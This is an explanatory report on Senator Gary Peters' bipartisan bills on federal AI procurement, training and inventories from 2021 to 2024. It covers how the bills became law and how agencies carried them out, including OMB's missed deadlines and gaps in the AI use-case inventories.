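# Gary Peters' bipartisan AI legislation as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2021–2024

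## The committee, its chair and how its bills become law

Gary Peters, a Democratic senator from Michigan, chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs from February 3, 2021 to January 3, 2025. As chair, he wrote a series of bills on artificial intelligence, nearly always with a Republican co-author, and some became law. These laws govern how federal agencies buy AI systems, how they train the staff who buy them, and what they disclose about the systems they use. The laws affect companies that develop AI mainly through the terms of government contracts.

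Peters was an investment adviser, a Navy Reserve officer and a state legislator before he joined the House in 2009. He moved to the Senate in 2015. He was the committee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, for two years before he became chair in February 2021.

### What the committee controls

The Senate's rules give each committee a list of subjects, and a new bill normally goes to the committee whose list covers it. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reprints its list in *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025). The list includes the federal civil service, government information, the organization of the executive branch, the census, the national archives and the Postal Service. The committee also has a standing duty to study "the efficiency, economy, and effectiveness of all agencies and departments".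 Interstate commerce and consumer protection are not on the list, so a bill to license AI developers would most likely go to another committee.

Chairing the committee therefore did much to determine which AI subject Peters legislated on. When an agency uses software to help decide who receives a benefit, this raises questions of government information, staff competence and agency management, all of which fall under the committee's jurisdiction. Peters also started with federal AI use because he believed that rules tested on the government could later serve as a model for the private sector, but even a chair without that belief would have found it the easiest AI subject to legislate on.

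The committee can investigate more widely than it can legislate. The Senate resolution authorizing its inquiries allows them to extend to the records of any person or corporation. In June 2024, Peters' staff published a report on how hedge funds use AI in trading. The report recommended reforms to financial regulation, which other committees largely handle.

### How a short statute becomes an instruction

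Congress seldom writes operating rules for agencies itself. It tells the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding instructions to federal agencies, to write the rules by a set deadline. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Peters' later laws build on, works this way.

Under the text that the U.S. Code prints in *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, the director of OMB had 180 days from enactment to publish a draft memorandum for public comment and 270 days to send a final one to the head of every agency. The memorandum had to do four things:

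- inform agency policies on acquiring and using AI, and identify which officials are responsible;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to AI use while protecting civil rights, civil liberties and security;
- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects;
- give agencies a template for their own plans.

Each agency then had 180 days to post a plan for following the memorandum, or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years.

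The act also created an AI Center of Excellence inside the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing and property, to advise other agencies and publish information about their AI projects. That part of the act expired five years after enactment. The act also required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, to create or update a job category for AI work and to forecast how many employees in that category each agency would need two and five years ahead.

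OMB missed the act's 270-day deadline, which ran out in September 2021, and more than a year later it still had not issued a final memorandum. As the act's second anniversary approached, Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican and by then the committee's ranking member, wrote to OMB's director to ask for it. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, quotes Portman's warning that without guidance the value of the government's AI systems would "remain in doubt". OMB issued the memorandum in March 2024, about two and a half years late, by then also acting on an executive order from President Biden.

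OMB's eventual memorandum was much firmer than the statute. The passage in the act uses the verbs "inform", "recommend", "identify" and "provide", and does not require agencies to switch anything off. The memorandum required them to switch off AI that failed its risk management requirements. One member of the public questioned whether OMB had the legal power to demand this. OMB (2024) answered in its published response to comments that the power came from the AI in Government Act together with the Advancing American AI Act, one of Peters' laws of 2022. The commenter's doubt is understandable on the wording of the 2020 act alone. OMB replaced the previous administration's guidance in 2025, under President Trump, but the law firm Hunton reports in *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* that agencies must still pause or stop "high-impact" AI that falls short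 of the minimum practices. They must also offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year.

Modest-looking bills could matter because a few paragraphs of statute gave OMB a legal basis for detailed orders to nearly the whole executive branch. Much of what those orders require therefore depends on who runs OMB.

### From introduction to signature

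The AI in Government Act also shows the route a committee bill takes. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Senate version on May 8, 2019, and the Senate referred it to the committee the same day. The reported text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1363* (2019), lists Republicans Cory Gardner and Portman and Democrats Kamala Harris and Peters as the original cosponsors.

The bill next needed a committee vote, which takes place at a business meeting. Members can amend a bill there, and a majority can order it reported, which means approving it and sending it to the full Senate. According to the legislative tracker BillSponsor's *Senate Bill 1363* page, the committee ordered the bill reported on November 6, 2019, with an amendment that replaced the whole text. After such a vote, the staff prepare a written report explaining the bill's purpose and what each section would do. The committee filed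 its report, *AI in Government Act of 2019*, almost seven months after the vote, on June 1, 2020, and the bill went onto the Senate's legislative calendar that day as number 456.

The calendar lists the bills that the Senate may take up, but the Senate does not have to take up any of them. A bill on the calendar has two realistic ways forward.

One route is for a bill to pass on its own. The Senate has little floor time for small bills, so it usually passes them by unanimous consent. A senator asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill passes without a recorded vote. A single objection blocks this route. The House has a comparable shortcut, called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to forty minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. The House used it on September 14, 2020, to pass its own version of the AI in Government Act.

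The other way for a bill to become law is to be attached to a larger bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Congress enacted the AI in Government Act this way, including its text in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, the spending law of December 27, 2020, nearly twenty months after Schatz introduced the bill.

A more regular vehicle is the defense authorization act, a yearly defense policy law that Congress reliably passes and to which members attach many unrelated bills. The second of the earlier AI laws passed as part of this act, also at the end of 2020. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to study each year how AI is improving deepfakes, which are forged videos or other media that look or sound real, and to report to Congress. It does not ban deepfakes or regulate the tools for making them.

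Politico's Brendan Bordelon, in a July 2023 profile that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs excerpted in *ICYMI*, credits Peters with introducing the deepfake bill and also calls the AI in Government Act his. The second claim overstates Peters' role. He was one of four cosponsors, and Vote Smart's *House Passes Gardner, Schatz, Portman, Harris Bipartisan Legislation*, a copy of Gardner's press release, named only the four senators in its title as the bill's Senate authors. Bordelon is more accurate on procedure. He wrote that two Peters AI bills then on the Senate calendar would more likely become law inside a "must-pass package" than by a vote of their own.

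A bill must also become law before the two-year Congress ends, or its sponsor must start again. Peters introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, a bill on buying and using AI, in June 2024. The committee filed its report on the bill on December 16, according to the front page of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4495* (2024), which left eighteen days, including the holidays, before the Congress ended.

Most bills fail at some point in this process. By the committee's own count for 2023 and 2024, the Senate referred 568 Senate and House bills to it. The committee reported 169, and 97 measures became law, 68 of which named post offices.

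### The Republican partners

The 2020 House debate on the AI in Government Act offers an early explanation of why Republicans would join a Democrat on AI rules. Members of both parties spoke for the bill, and their reasons overlapped. Because it covered the government's own conduct, a member could support it for both efficiency and oversight. In the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, focused on money, citing an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that automation could save the government up to 1.2 billion working hours and $41 billion a year. He also pointed out that President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI had not set accountability rules for agencies that used the technology, and that this bill would. Carolyn Maloney, the New York Democrat who managed the bill, spoke of privacy and constitutional rights, and of agencies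 short of resources in the pandemic.

Peters had a natural partner in Portman, who was the committee's ranking member, or top Republican, in 2021 and 2022 and had backed the 2020 act. Portman wanted federal AI to be "effective, ethical, and accountable", as he put it in his letter to OMB, and complained that the executive branch was moving too slowly. When a chair and ranking member agree, they can settle most disputes before a bill reaches a vote.

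Portman left the Senate at the start of 2023. Rand Paul of Kentucky, who replaced him as ranking member, opposed key AI bills, and Peters went to other Republicans for co-authors. The four who matter most here are James Lankford of Oklahoma, Mike Braun of Indiana, John Cornyn of Texas and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, of whom only Lankford sat on the committee. The majority side held eight seats to the Republicans' seven, so Peters could report a bill without any Republican votes if his own side voted together. A Republican co-author from outside the committee was more useful later, on the Senate floor, where the bills needed unanimous consent.

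Lankford and Braun joined Peters on the Transparent Automated Governance Act, or TAG Act. It would have directed OMB to write guidance for agencies on notifying people who deal with certain automated systems and giving them a human review of adverse decisions. *Lankford Wants Transparency When the Federal Government Uses AI*, from the Office of Senator James Lankford, gives the senators' stated reasons. Lankford saw AI as a tool for better customer service, but wanted agencies to weigh security, privacy and unintended consequences before they "turn any process or decision over to a computer". Braun said that no American should have to wonder whether they are talking to a person when they deal with the government, and that no decisions should be made "without humans in the driver's seat". Peters spoke of taxpayers getting answers about why a system had made a decision. The three positions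 are similar. Even without a theory of AI risk, a conservative who distrusts federal agencies has an obvious reason to want notice and appeal when an agency automates its decisions.

Braun also co-wrote the AI Leadership Training Act, which would have trained federal managers to judge when an AI system suits their agency's work.

The bills with Cornyn and Tillis mostly concern how agencies manage AI. The AI LEAD Act, with Cornyn, would have given every agency a chief AI officer, a strategy and a board of senior officials to coordinate its use of AI. The PREPARED for AI Act, with Tillis, would have required agencies to assess the risks of an AI system before buying it and allowed them to run pilot programs with faster, more flexible purchasing. Two more Republicans took part in related bills, Todd Young of Indiana in one on agency data and Ted Cruz of Texas in one on technology purchasing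 in general.

### How much Peters got through

During 2021 and 2022, the president signed 19 bills that Peters had sponsored, only one of which, the AI Training Act, is about AI. Peters' office announced the figure in a press release carried by Michigan Business Network. Citing the Congressional Research Service and the Senate Historical Office, it said no senator had had as many bills signed in one Congress for more than 40 years. The other bills cover subjects including school cybersecurity, chemicals in firefighting foam, pets in natural disasters, efficient light bulbs in federal buildings and a post office in Baraga, Michigan. The list leaves out the Advancing American AI Act, one of Peters' main AI laws, because it passed as part of a defense authorization act rather than as a separate bill.

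For 2023 and 2024, the Office of Senator Gary Peters' *118th Congress in Review* reports 15 such laws, while the committee credits him with 11, probably because some bills, such as those on veterans' burials, went through other committees. None of the AI bills described above was among these laws. According to Daily Press' *Sen. Gary Peters bids farewell to Senate* (2026), the nonpartisan Center for Effective Lawmaking ranked Peters the most effective member in each of the past three Congresses. Any chair has an advantage in such a ranking because the chair largely decides which bills the committee votes on. In 2023 and 2024, the committee sent 72 of Peters' own bills to the Senate floor.

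Peters became ranking member again in January 2025, when Republicans took control of the Senate and Paul became chair. Later that month, he announced that he would not run again in 2026. In his farewell speech on December 2, 2026, he advised colleagues to keep to their principles but "never be shy from finding common ground" (Carmody, 2026, *Outgoing US Senator Gary Peters urges Congress to stand by principles*).

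## Peters' views on AI risk and the case for starting with government

Peters set out most of his thinking on AI at four committee hearings in 2023. The first, on March 8, surveyed AI's risks and benefits. The second, on May 16, covered AI inside the government, and the third, on September 14, covered how agencies buy it. The last, on November 8, was about history and philosophy. Peters praised the technology at all four. He most often warned of an everyday danger, that a system would make a wrong or unfair decision about someone and nobody could explain why.

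### Decisions that nobody can explain

In March, Peters called the lack of transparency and accountability one of AI's greatest challenges. He said that even the engineers who design a model often do not fully understand how it reaches its results. He linked this problem to discrimination by race, sex, age or disability (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He gave the examples of criminal justice, college admissions and home loans, where a person may lose out without knowing that AI played a part.

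Peters asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser, what could go wrong when an algorithm is opaque. Venkatasubramanian answered that people who do not know how a system works cannot tell when it is failing. A program that reads tissue scans might miss a cancer or report one that is not there, and nobody would know. Peters then asked whether larger datasets would cure bias. Venkatasubramanian said they would not if the extra data had the same bias. He described a hiring system that had learned from a company's past decisions, which favored men. It began rejecting applicants whose résumés suggested they were women, for instance by listing Smith College.

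Another witness, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, described a case from Peters' home state of Michigan, where an automated unemployment insurance system had wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's claims as fraudulent. People already short of money had their wages and bank accounts seized, and some went bankrupt. The state later paid victims millions of dollars. Givens blamed errors in the system's design rather than an inscrutable advanced model, so a law limited to the most advanced AI probably would not have applied.

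By May, Peters' examples came from government too. *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (Peters, 2023), written for the second hearing, cited a study of an algorithm that the Internal Revenue Service used to choose whom to audit. The algorithm was wrongly more likely to pick Black taxpayers than white ones, and the agency lacked the data and training to notice. Peters also said that at least a dozen states had used algorithms to decide who qualified for disability benefits. Thousands of people lost help that let them live independently, with little chance to learn why or to appeal. The remedies he listed were inventories of the government's AI systems, regular audits and standards for purchases.

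Privacy came up at every hearing, usually more briefly. In March, Peters asked about biometric data, such as face scans. Givens pointed out that people cannot replace a stolen faceprint, and that agencies that require a good selfie before paying benefits shut out people without a suitable phone. Peters also asked about software marketed as able to read emotions from faces, and Venkatasubramanian called most such claims "completely bogus". In May, Peters said that existing privacy laws were not designed for the amount of data AI uses. In September, he raised a problem specific to purchasing, that a vendor might use federal data to train its commercial models.

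### Jobs, skills and China

Peters said in March that AI could disrupt the workplace and that it should assist workers, not replace them. After that he spoke much more about skills than about lost jobs, mainly the skills of federal employees who buy or supervise AI. He returned to the subject of workers at a November hearing, recalling the unfair wages and child labor of the Industrial Revolution and the unions and regulation that followed. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, testified at that hearing that automation accounted for more than half of the rise in American inequality. None of the committee's AI bills dealt with workers whom AI might displace.

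Peters emphasized China only in March, when he warned that if the United States fell behind, Americans might have to buy AI from Chinese suppliers and so depend on tools that an adversary had built with little accountability. Like much else in his approach, this concern was about buying AI. His three later opening statements did not name China and mentioned American leadership or development only in general terms, if at all.

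Peters also discussed deepfakes and other false content in the March statement and warned that, at worst, they could cause "widespread panic and fear". He said little about them in his later statements, even though he had written the 2019 deepfake bill.

### Catastrophic risk

In March, Peters asked Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, how worried people should be about AI finding biotoxins or chemical warfare agents. Matheny said he was very worried, that the most dangerous pathogens are ones people can construct rather than natural ones, and that AI could speed up that work. In his opening testimony, he had asked the government to consider creating a regulatory framework for AI and tracking where powerful AI hardware goes and what people use it for. He had also asked it to put safety and security requirements into federal purchases. Peters' AI bills took up only the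 purchasing idea.

Peters and Portman had already written a broader law on catastrophes, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed as part of the defense authorization act of December 2022. It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats that could set back human civilization, including threats from emerging technologies. RAND carried out the assessment and published it in 2024, covering AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The law also called for planning, but put no duties on AI developers.

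*Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Adkins, 2023) reports on the November hearing and includes a transcript. Peters spoke of risks to democracy, civil liberties and "human agency", and said that piecemeal policy would not be enough. It was Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, who raised the possibility of AI destroying humanity, and he doubted that Congress could do anything about it. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, replied that regulation had made flying safer than driving. Johnson was not persuaded, because aircraft, and even nuclear weapons, seemed to him completely different from a system that learns and might become self-aware.

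Peters did not pursue this and instead asked more broadly whether "unfettered technological innovation" would solve everyone's problems. All three witnesses said no. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, then asked about the misuse of AI in bioengineering and the nuclear field. The witnesses were an economist, a philosopher and a constitutional lawyer, and none specialized in the safety of advanced models. Acemoglu thought the focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, distracted from more useful tools.

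Peters did not mention people losing control of AI in any of his four opening statements, and he did not base his AI bills on catastrophic AI risk. He did pay attention to other catastrophic risks. In 2024, he and Paul investigated high-risk biological research, and the committee held two hearings on it.

### The hedge fund inquiry

The June 2024 staff report on hedge funds is the main example of Peters closely examining private-sector AI. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's summary, the staff found that financial regulators were not keeping pace with AI and had only recently begun to examine how existing rules applied to it. The staff also found no baseline standards to keep trading systems from creating unintended risks. They thought the danger to investors and markets could grow as more funds used AI for more purposes, and that the same concerns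 applied across financial services.

These findings point to a weakness in a strategy built on federal purchasing. Better federal contract terms would not affect a hedge fund that builds a trading system for its own use, because the fund is not selling the system to the government.

### Why Peters wanted to start with the government

Peters' case combines a claim about markets with a claim about politics.

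The market claim rests first on how much the government buys. William Roberts, who had run purchasing for the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, told the September hearing that the federal government is "the largest buyer in the world". Daniel Ho of Stanford University predicted that it would be one of the largest purchasers of AI, in the Politico profile that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs excerpted. Peters said that agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors.

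Peters argued in September that private industry had no standard way to evaluate AI systems for risk and trustworthiness, so the government, as a large buyer, had a chance to shape one through its contracts. In the hearing record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), Roberts said that an agency can use responsible design as a criterion when it chooses between bidders, and can then include it in the tests that the winning product has to pass. His team had asked companies for a quality control plan showing how they would follow the Defense Department's five principles for responsible AI. Most of the team's projects carried little risk, so it could save its closest attention for areas such as health and warfighting.

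Congress could also use federal purchasing to test rules before applying them to companies, such as requirements that agencies notify people about automated decisions and hear their appeals. Vallor supported this approach in November, saying that Congress could begin "where we already have some power", with federal agencies' own use of AI.

The political claim is that senators need practice before regulating the market. Peters told Politico that members first had to become acquainted and comfortable with the subject, and "then you can go broader and bigger". This is separate from the claim that federal contracts would change commercial products, and either could be true without the other.

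### The licensing alternative

Other senators wanted to begin with the companies. On May 16, 2023, the day of Peters' second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists four members of Peters' committee as present: Blumenthal, Hawley, Padilla and Ossoff.

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later wrote a framework for a new oversight body that would license new AI models. Blumenthal told Peters' committee in September that the framework would also require testing, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. It would require companies to disclose when they were using AI, and it included ways to hold them accountable and enforce the rules.

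Blumenthal's reasons were more urgent than Peters'. On July 25, 2023, he held another hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Principles for Regulation*. He cited experts who warned that AI could create biological threats and interfere with nuclear weapons, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He said Congress's mistake with social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger". Someone who expects such dangers soon has little reason to spend years testing rules on federal agencies first.

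Still, Blumenthal treated the two approaches as compatible. He told Peters that he would cosponsor the TAG Act, which dealt with notice and appeals for automated decisions, because disclosure was also essential to his own framework, and he suggested combining their efforts. But a licensing body could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it, whereas a contract term binds only a company that wants the government's business. Venkatasubramanian, who supported rules for federal AI, had urged Congress in March to also cover private systems that affect people.

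### How well the argument holds up

The claim that federal terms would spread through the market was mostly a prediction. In their opening statements in September, none of the five witnesses gave an example of a vendor changing an AI product for all its customers because an agency had demanded it. Michael Shellenberger, a writer whom Paul had invited, came closest when he warned that a Pentagon research program begun in 2015 had led directly to AI tools that social media companies now used. If he was right, federal money can shape commercial AI, but this money paid for research and did not come with purchase conditions.

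Some of the testimony gives reasons to expect less spillover. Devaki Raj, whose startup CrowdAI had sold AI to the government, said that commercial systems need retraining on an agency's own data. Her company's model for finding remote airstrips, which drug traffickers often use, found all of them but also flagged so many dirt roads that it was little use to analysts. Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University advised agencies to buy AI for specific uses and avoid general-purpose systems. This is sensible advice for a buyer, but the more a vendor tailors a product to one agency, the less reason it has to extend that agency's terms to its other customers.

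Agencies also have to write the terms and enforce them. When Lankford, Peters' partner on the TAG Act, asked the September panel for a concise definition of responsible AI, there was a long pause. Raj then spoke of equal protection, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said the answer depended on the use. *Congress Discusses How To Govern The Acquisition of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Crowell, cites a witness who warned that it is hard to define the requirements well enough to use them to choose between bidders. Roberts added that the government can put strong language in a contract and then neglect it, because after the award people focus on whether the tool works.

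As a partial remedy, Hassan asked whether AI could be evaluated through a program like FedRAMP, the existing government program in which one agency vets cloud computing services for the others. Roberts thought it would help. A single federal test would matter more to a vendor than different terms from each agency.

Paul's objection was more basic because he saw the government itself as the danger. He accused federal agencies of pressing social media companies to remove lawful speech, and asked how contract terms and transparency could fix AI when the two parties could not agree on what the First Amendment protects. He did not oppose better contracting or oversight, but he did not trust the people who would be in charge of them.

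Peters had hoped to use the government's purchasing power to promote fairness and accountability, but that power can easily serve other ends. In July 2025, President Trump's order against "woke AI" told agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if they met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace but could be choosy about what it bought. Such an order would bear out Peters' prediction only if vendors responded by changing their products for everyone, rather than making a separate version for the government.

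When Peters lost the chair in January 2025, the political half of the argument, that small bills would lead to bigger ones, had not been borne out. Congress had passed neither his AI bills from the previous two years nor a licensing law.

Peters himself kept to modest proposals. In 2025, he and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, reintroduced a bill directing the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to define AI jobs and the skills they require. According to his office's *Senator Peters Reintroduces Bipartisan Bill to Boost America’s AI Workforce Pipeline*, the bill was meant to give workers a route to well-paid jobs and help schools and employers train them. Unlike his earlier training bills, which focused on federal employees, it covered the whole workforce, but it placed no limits on the AI that companies could build.

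## The laws enacted in 2022 and what agencies did with them

Two of Peters' AI bills, both written with Portman, became law in late 2022. The AI Training Act, which President Biden signed on October 17, requires OMB to offer AI training to the federal employees who buy and manage technology. The Advancing American AI Act became law on December 23 as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. It covers contract terms, public inventories of AI uses and pilot projects. OMB started the training on time but was late with the contract terms. Agencies now list thousands of AI uses in their public inventories, but the inventories have many gaps.

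### Training and scholarships

The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or AI Training Act, covers employees who work in program management, systems development and testing, contracting, logistics and cost estimating. Agency heads can add other staff. The law does not apply to the Defense Department, the government's largest buyer, or to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

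The training must cover six topics:

- the science behind AI and how it works;
- the basic technical features of AI systems;
- how AI can benefit the government;
- its risks, including discrimination and risks to privacy;
- ways to reduce those risks;
- future trends, including those in homeland and national security.

OMB had a year to start the training program. It must offer the program at least once a year, update it at least every two years, and measure how many of the covered employees take part. The law does not require anyone to attend. It expires on October 17, 2032.

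The first series ran from September 18 to 28, 2023, ending less than three weeks before the deadline. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI designed it for the General Services Administration (GSA), which ran the program with OMB. According to GSA's *AICoP FY23 Report*, 4,842 federal employees attended at least one of the six sessions. The report's total of 13,598 counts people once for each session they attended. About a third of attendees held leadership roles.

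The 2024 series was larger, with 21 sessions in separate tracks for purchasing, leadership and technical staff. GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports that more than 14,000 people registered. Partway through the series, GSA had reported over 12,000 registrations, up 41 percent from the year before. That implies that about 9,000 people registered in 2023 and only a little over half of them attended. If the same share attended in 2024, the audience was between 7,000 and 8,000.

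The sessions were open to government employees at all levels, and neither year's published figures count purchasing staff separately. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the workforce named in the law the sessions reached.

GSA has since turned the 2024 sessions into e-learning modules. It has also offered a free live course with three short quizzes, which participants must answer but don't have to get right. In October 2026, the only upcoming event on GSA's *Events and training* page was a hackathon. GSA does not appear to have published attendance figures for 2025 or 2026. A June 2025 House bill would extend the training to supervisors and managers and put GSA in charge of it, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*.

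To train AI specialists for the public sector, Congress created a scholarship-for-service program in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, a law mainly about semiconductor manufacturing and research. The government pays for students' AI education, and they then work in the public sector. Peters had proposed the program in 2021 with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican. The National Science Foundation must review and update the program and publish information on how well public employers recruit and keep its graduates, according to a September 2025 list of federal AI duties by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

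### What the Advancing American AI Act requires

The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) makes up sections 7221 to 7228 of the defense law. The AI in Government Act of 2020 already required OMB to issue guidance to agencies. The 2022 act first requires OMB, when writing that guidance, to consider the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert commission set up by Congress, and the principles in President Trump's December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI. OMB also had to consider advice from privacy and civil rights experts, academics and industry.

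The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to issue policies on buying and using AI. Its privacy and civil rights officers had to take part, and the policies had to give "full consideration" to the effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The policies also had to cover protecting AI systems from misuse and sabotage. The department's inspector general had to identify what training the office's staff needed to audit AI.

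OMB had a year to develop "an initial means" of ensuring that AI contracts followed its guidance. Contracts would have to address civil rights and privacy, specify who owned the data a contractor handled, and include ways to protect training data and algorithms from tampering. Congress left OMB to decide how to do this, but exempted common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors and map navigation, from the requirements.

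The inventory provision gave OMB 60 days to start requiring every agency to list its current and planned AI uses. Agencies must share the lists with one another and publish them where practicable, but can withhold sensitive law enforcement, national security and other protected information. The Defense Department is exempt from this provision, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the whole act.

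The act is also meant to get agencies to use more AI. OMB had to choose four new uses of AI that would combine data from separate systems, and have agencies test them with commercially available technology. At least one had to concern supply chains or logistics, such as predicting demand for medical supplies. Another had to improve management, for instance by detecting fraud. Each agency involved had to plan for the system failing, learning from poor data or being manipulated. Another section raised a spending limit from $10 million to $25 million in an existing program for buying innovative commercial products, and extended the program to 2027.

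The contract and pilot provisions expire on December 23, 2027. The inventory requirement lasts until early 2028.

### How the bill changed on the way

Peters and Portman introduced the bill on April 22, 2021. The committee approved it on May 12, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket, but did not file its report until December 19, 2022, four days before the defense law took effect. The reported version, Congress' *Advancing American AI Act* (2021), shows the original text struck through, followed by the committee's replacement, so comparing both with the law reveals when each change was made.

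| | Bill as introduced | Committee's rewrite | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Yearly for 10 years | 5 years | 5 years, Defense Department exempt |
| AI that breaks OMB's guidance | Agencies must fix or retire it | No such duty | No such duty |
| Pilot projects | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Contract provision | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 5 years |
| Central public directory of AI uses | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
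| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Named adviser to OMB | Named adviser to OMB | Not named |
| Intelligence agencies | No general exemption | No general exemption | Exempt from the act |
| Funding | Authorized | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The most important provision dropped from the original bill would have required agencies to check each AI system already in operation against OMB's guidance, then bring it into line or stop using it. Without that requirement, an agency could list a badly run system and still satisfy the inventory provision. Trump's 2020 executive order contained a similar requirement, and OMB later imposed one in its memoranda, but executive orders and memoranda are easier to undo than statutes.

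The committee made this cut, along with the cuts to the pilots, the time limits and the funding. Its version still included the privacy board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on civil liberties. The final text removed the board and added the defense and intelligence exemptions. The bill texts contain no explanation for any of these changes, so blaming a particular agency or senator would be a guess.

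Some changes made the bill stronger. The original contract provision mentioned privacy and data ownership but not civil rights or the security of training data. The committee added both, along with the risk plans for the pilots. The final law also required agencies to use techniques in the pilots that protect personal data whenever feasible, and to start the inventories after 60 days rather than a year.

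### Which deadlines the agencies met

There was already reason to doubt that agencies would comply. In December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a study of the AI in Government Act and two of Trump's executive orders. Using public sources, they could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Roughly half or more of the agencies had not published an AI inventory.

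OMB met its deadline for training but missed the December 23, 2023, deadline for contract terms. It issued a memorandum on buying AI in September 2024, nine months late, and replaced it in April 2025. GAO was not satisfied with how OMB's AI guidance dealt with privacy, and in 2026 it recommended adding examples of known risks.

The Department of Homeland Security issued a policy on buying and using AI in August 2023, less than two months late. In June 2024, the department told GAO that a working group was still revising its AI policies and expected to finish by the end of January 2025.

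It is unclear whether the four pilots took place. The act required OMB to choose them by September 2023, start them by that December and have a working AI system in each by December 2025. GAO included the December 2025 requirement in its September 2025 list but did not report whether any pilot had begun. OMB declined to meet GAO's staff for that review and did not comment on the draft. The act also requires OMB to brief Congress on the pilots every year, but there appears to be no public account of these briefings.

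### What the inventories contain

Agencies were already preparing inventories of their AI uses under Trump's 2020 order when Congress required them by law. In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), GAO examined 23 large civilian agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, which ended before the act passed. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Five of the 20 inventories had complete information for every use. The rest had missing or inaccurate entries, and two listed systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

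GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, 16 of those agencies had not carried out theirs. Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO still found gaps in it.

The inventories have grown quickly since then. At 11 agencies that GAO compared, reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Agencies across the government reported 3,611 uses for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105 percent increase from a 2024 total of 1,757. Other accounts put the increase at about 70 percent, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The higher total is the better comparison because the lower one leaves out hundreds of uses that agencies reported for 2024.

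Even 70 percent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI but had begun listing research and development projects that it previously left out. The Energy Department's total has also risen and fallen over the years, partly because of changing views about which research counts.

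The 2025 inventories were late. OMB had told agencies to publish by December 2, then moved the deadline to January 28, 2026, citing the 43-day government shutdown. The Environmental Protection Agency released its list on February 10, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), and OMB published the combined inventory in April.

### Whether the inventories are good enough to use

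The inventories often omit information about safeguards for the AI systems that matter most to the public. OMB requires agencies to report extra information about testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that serve as the principal basis for important decisions about people. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories. Of those in operation, more than 85 percent lacked at least some of the required information. People outside an agency cannot tell from a missing entry whether the agency skipped the safeguard or only failed to report it.

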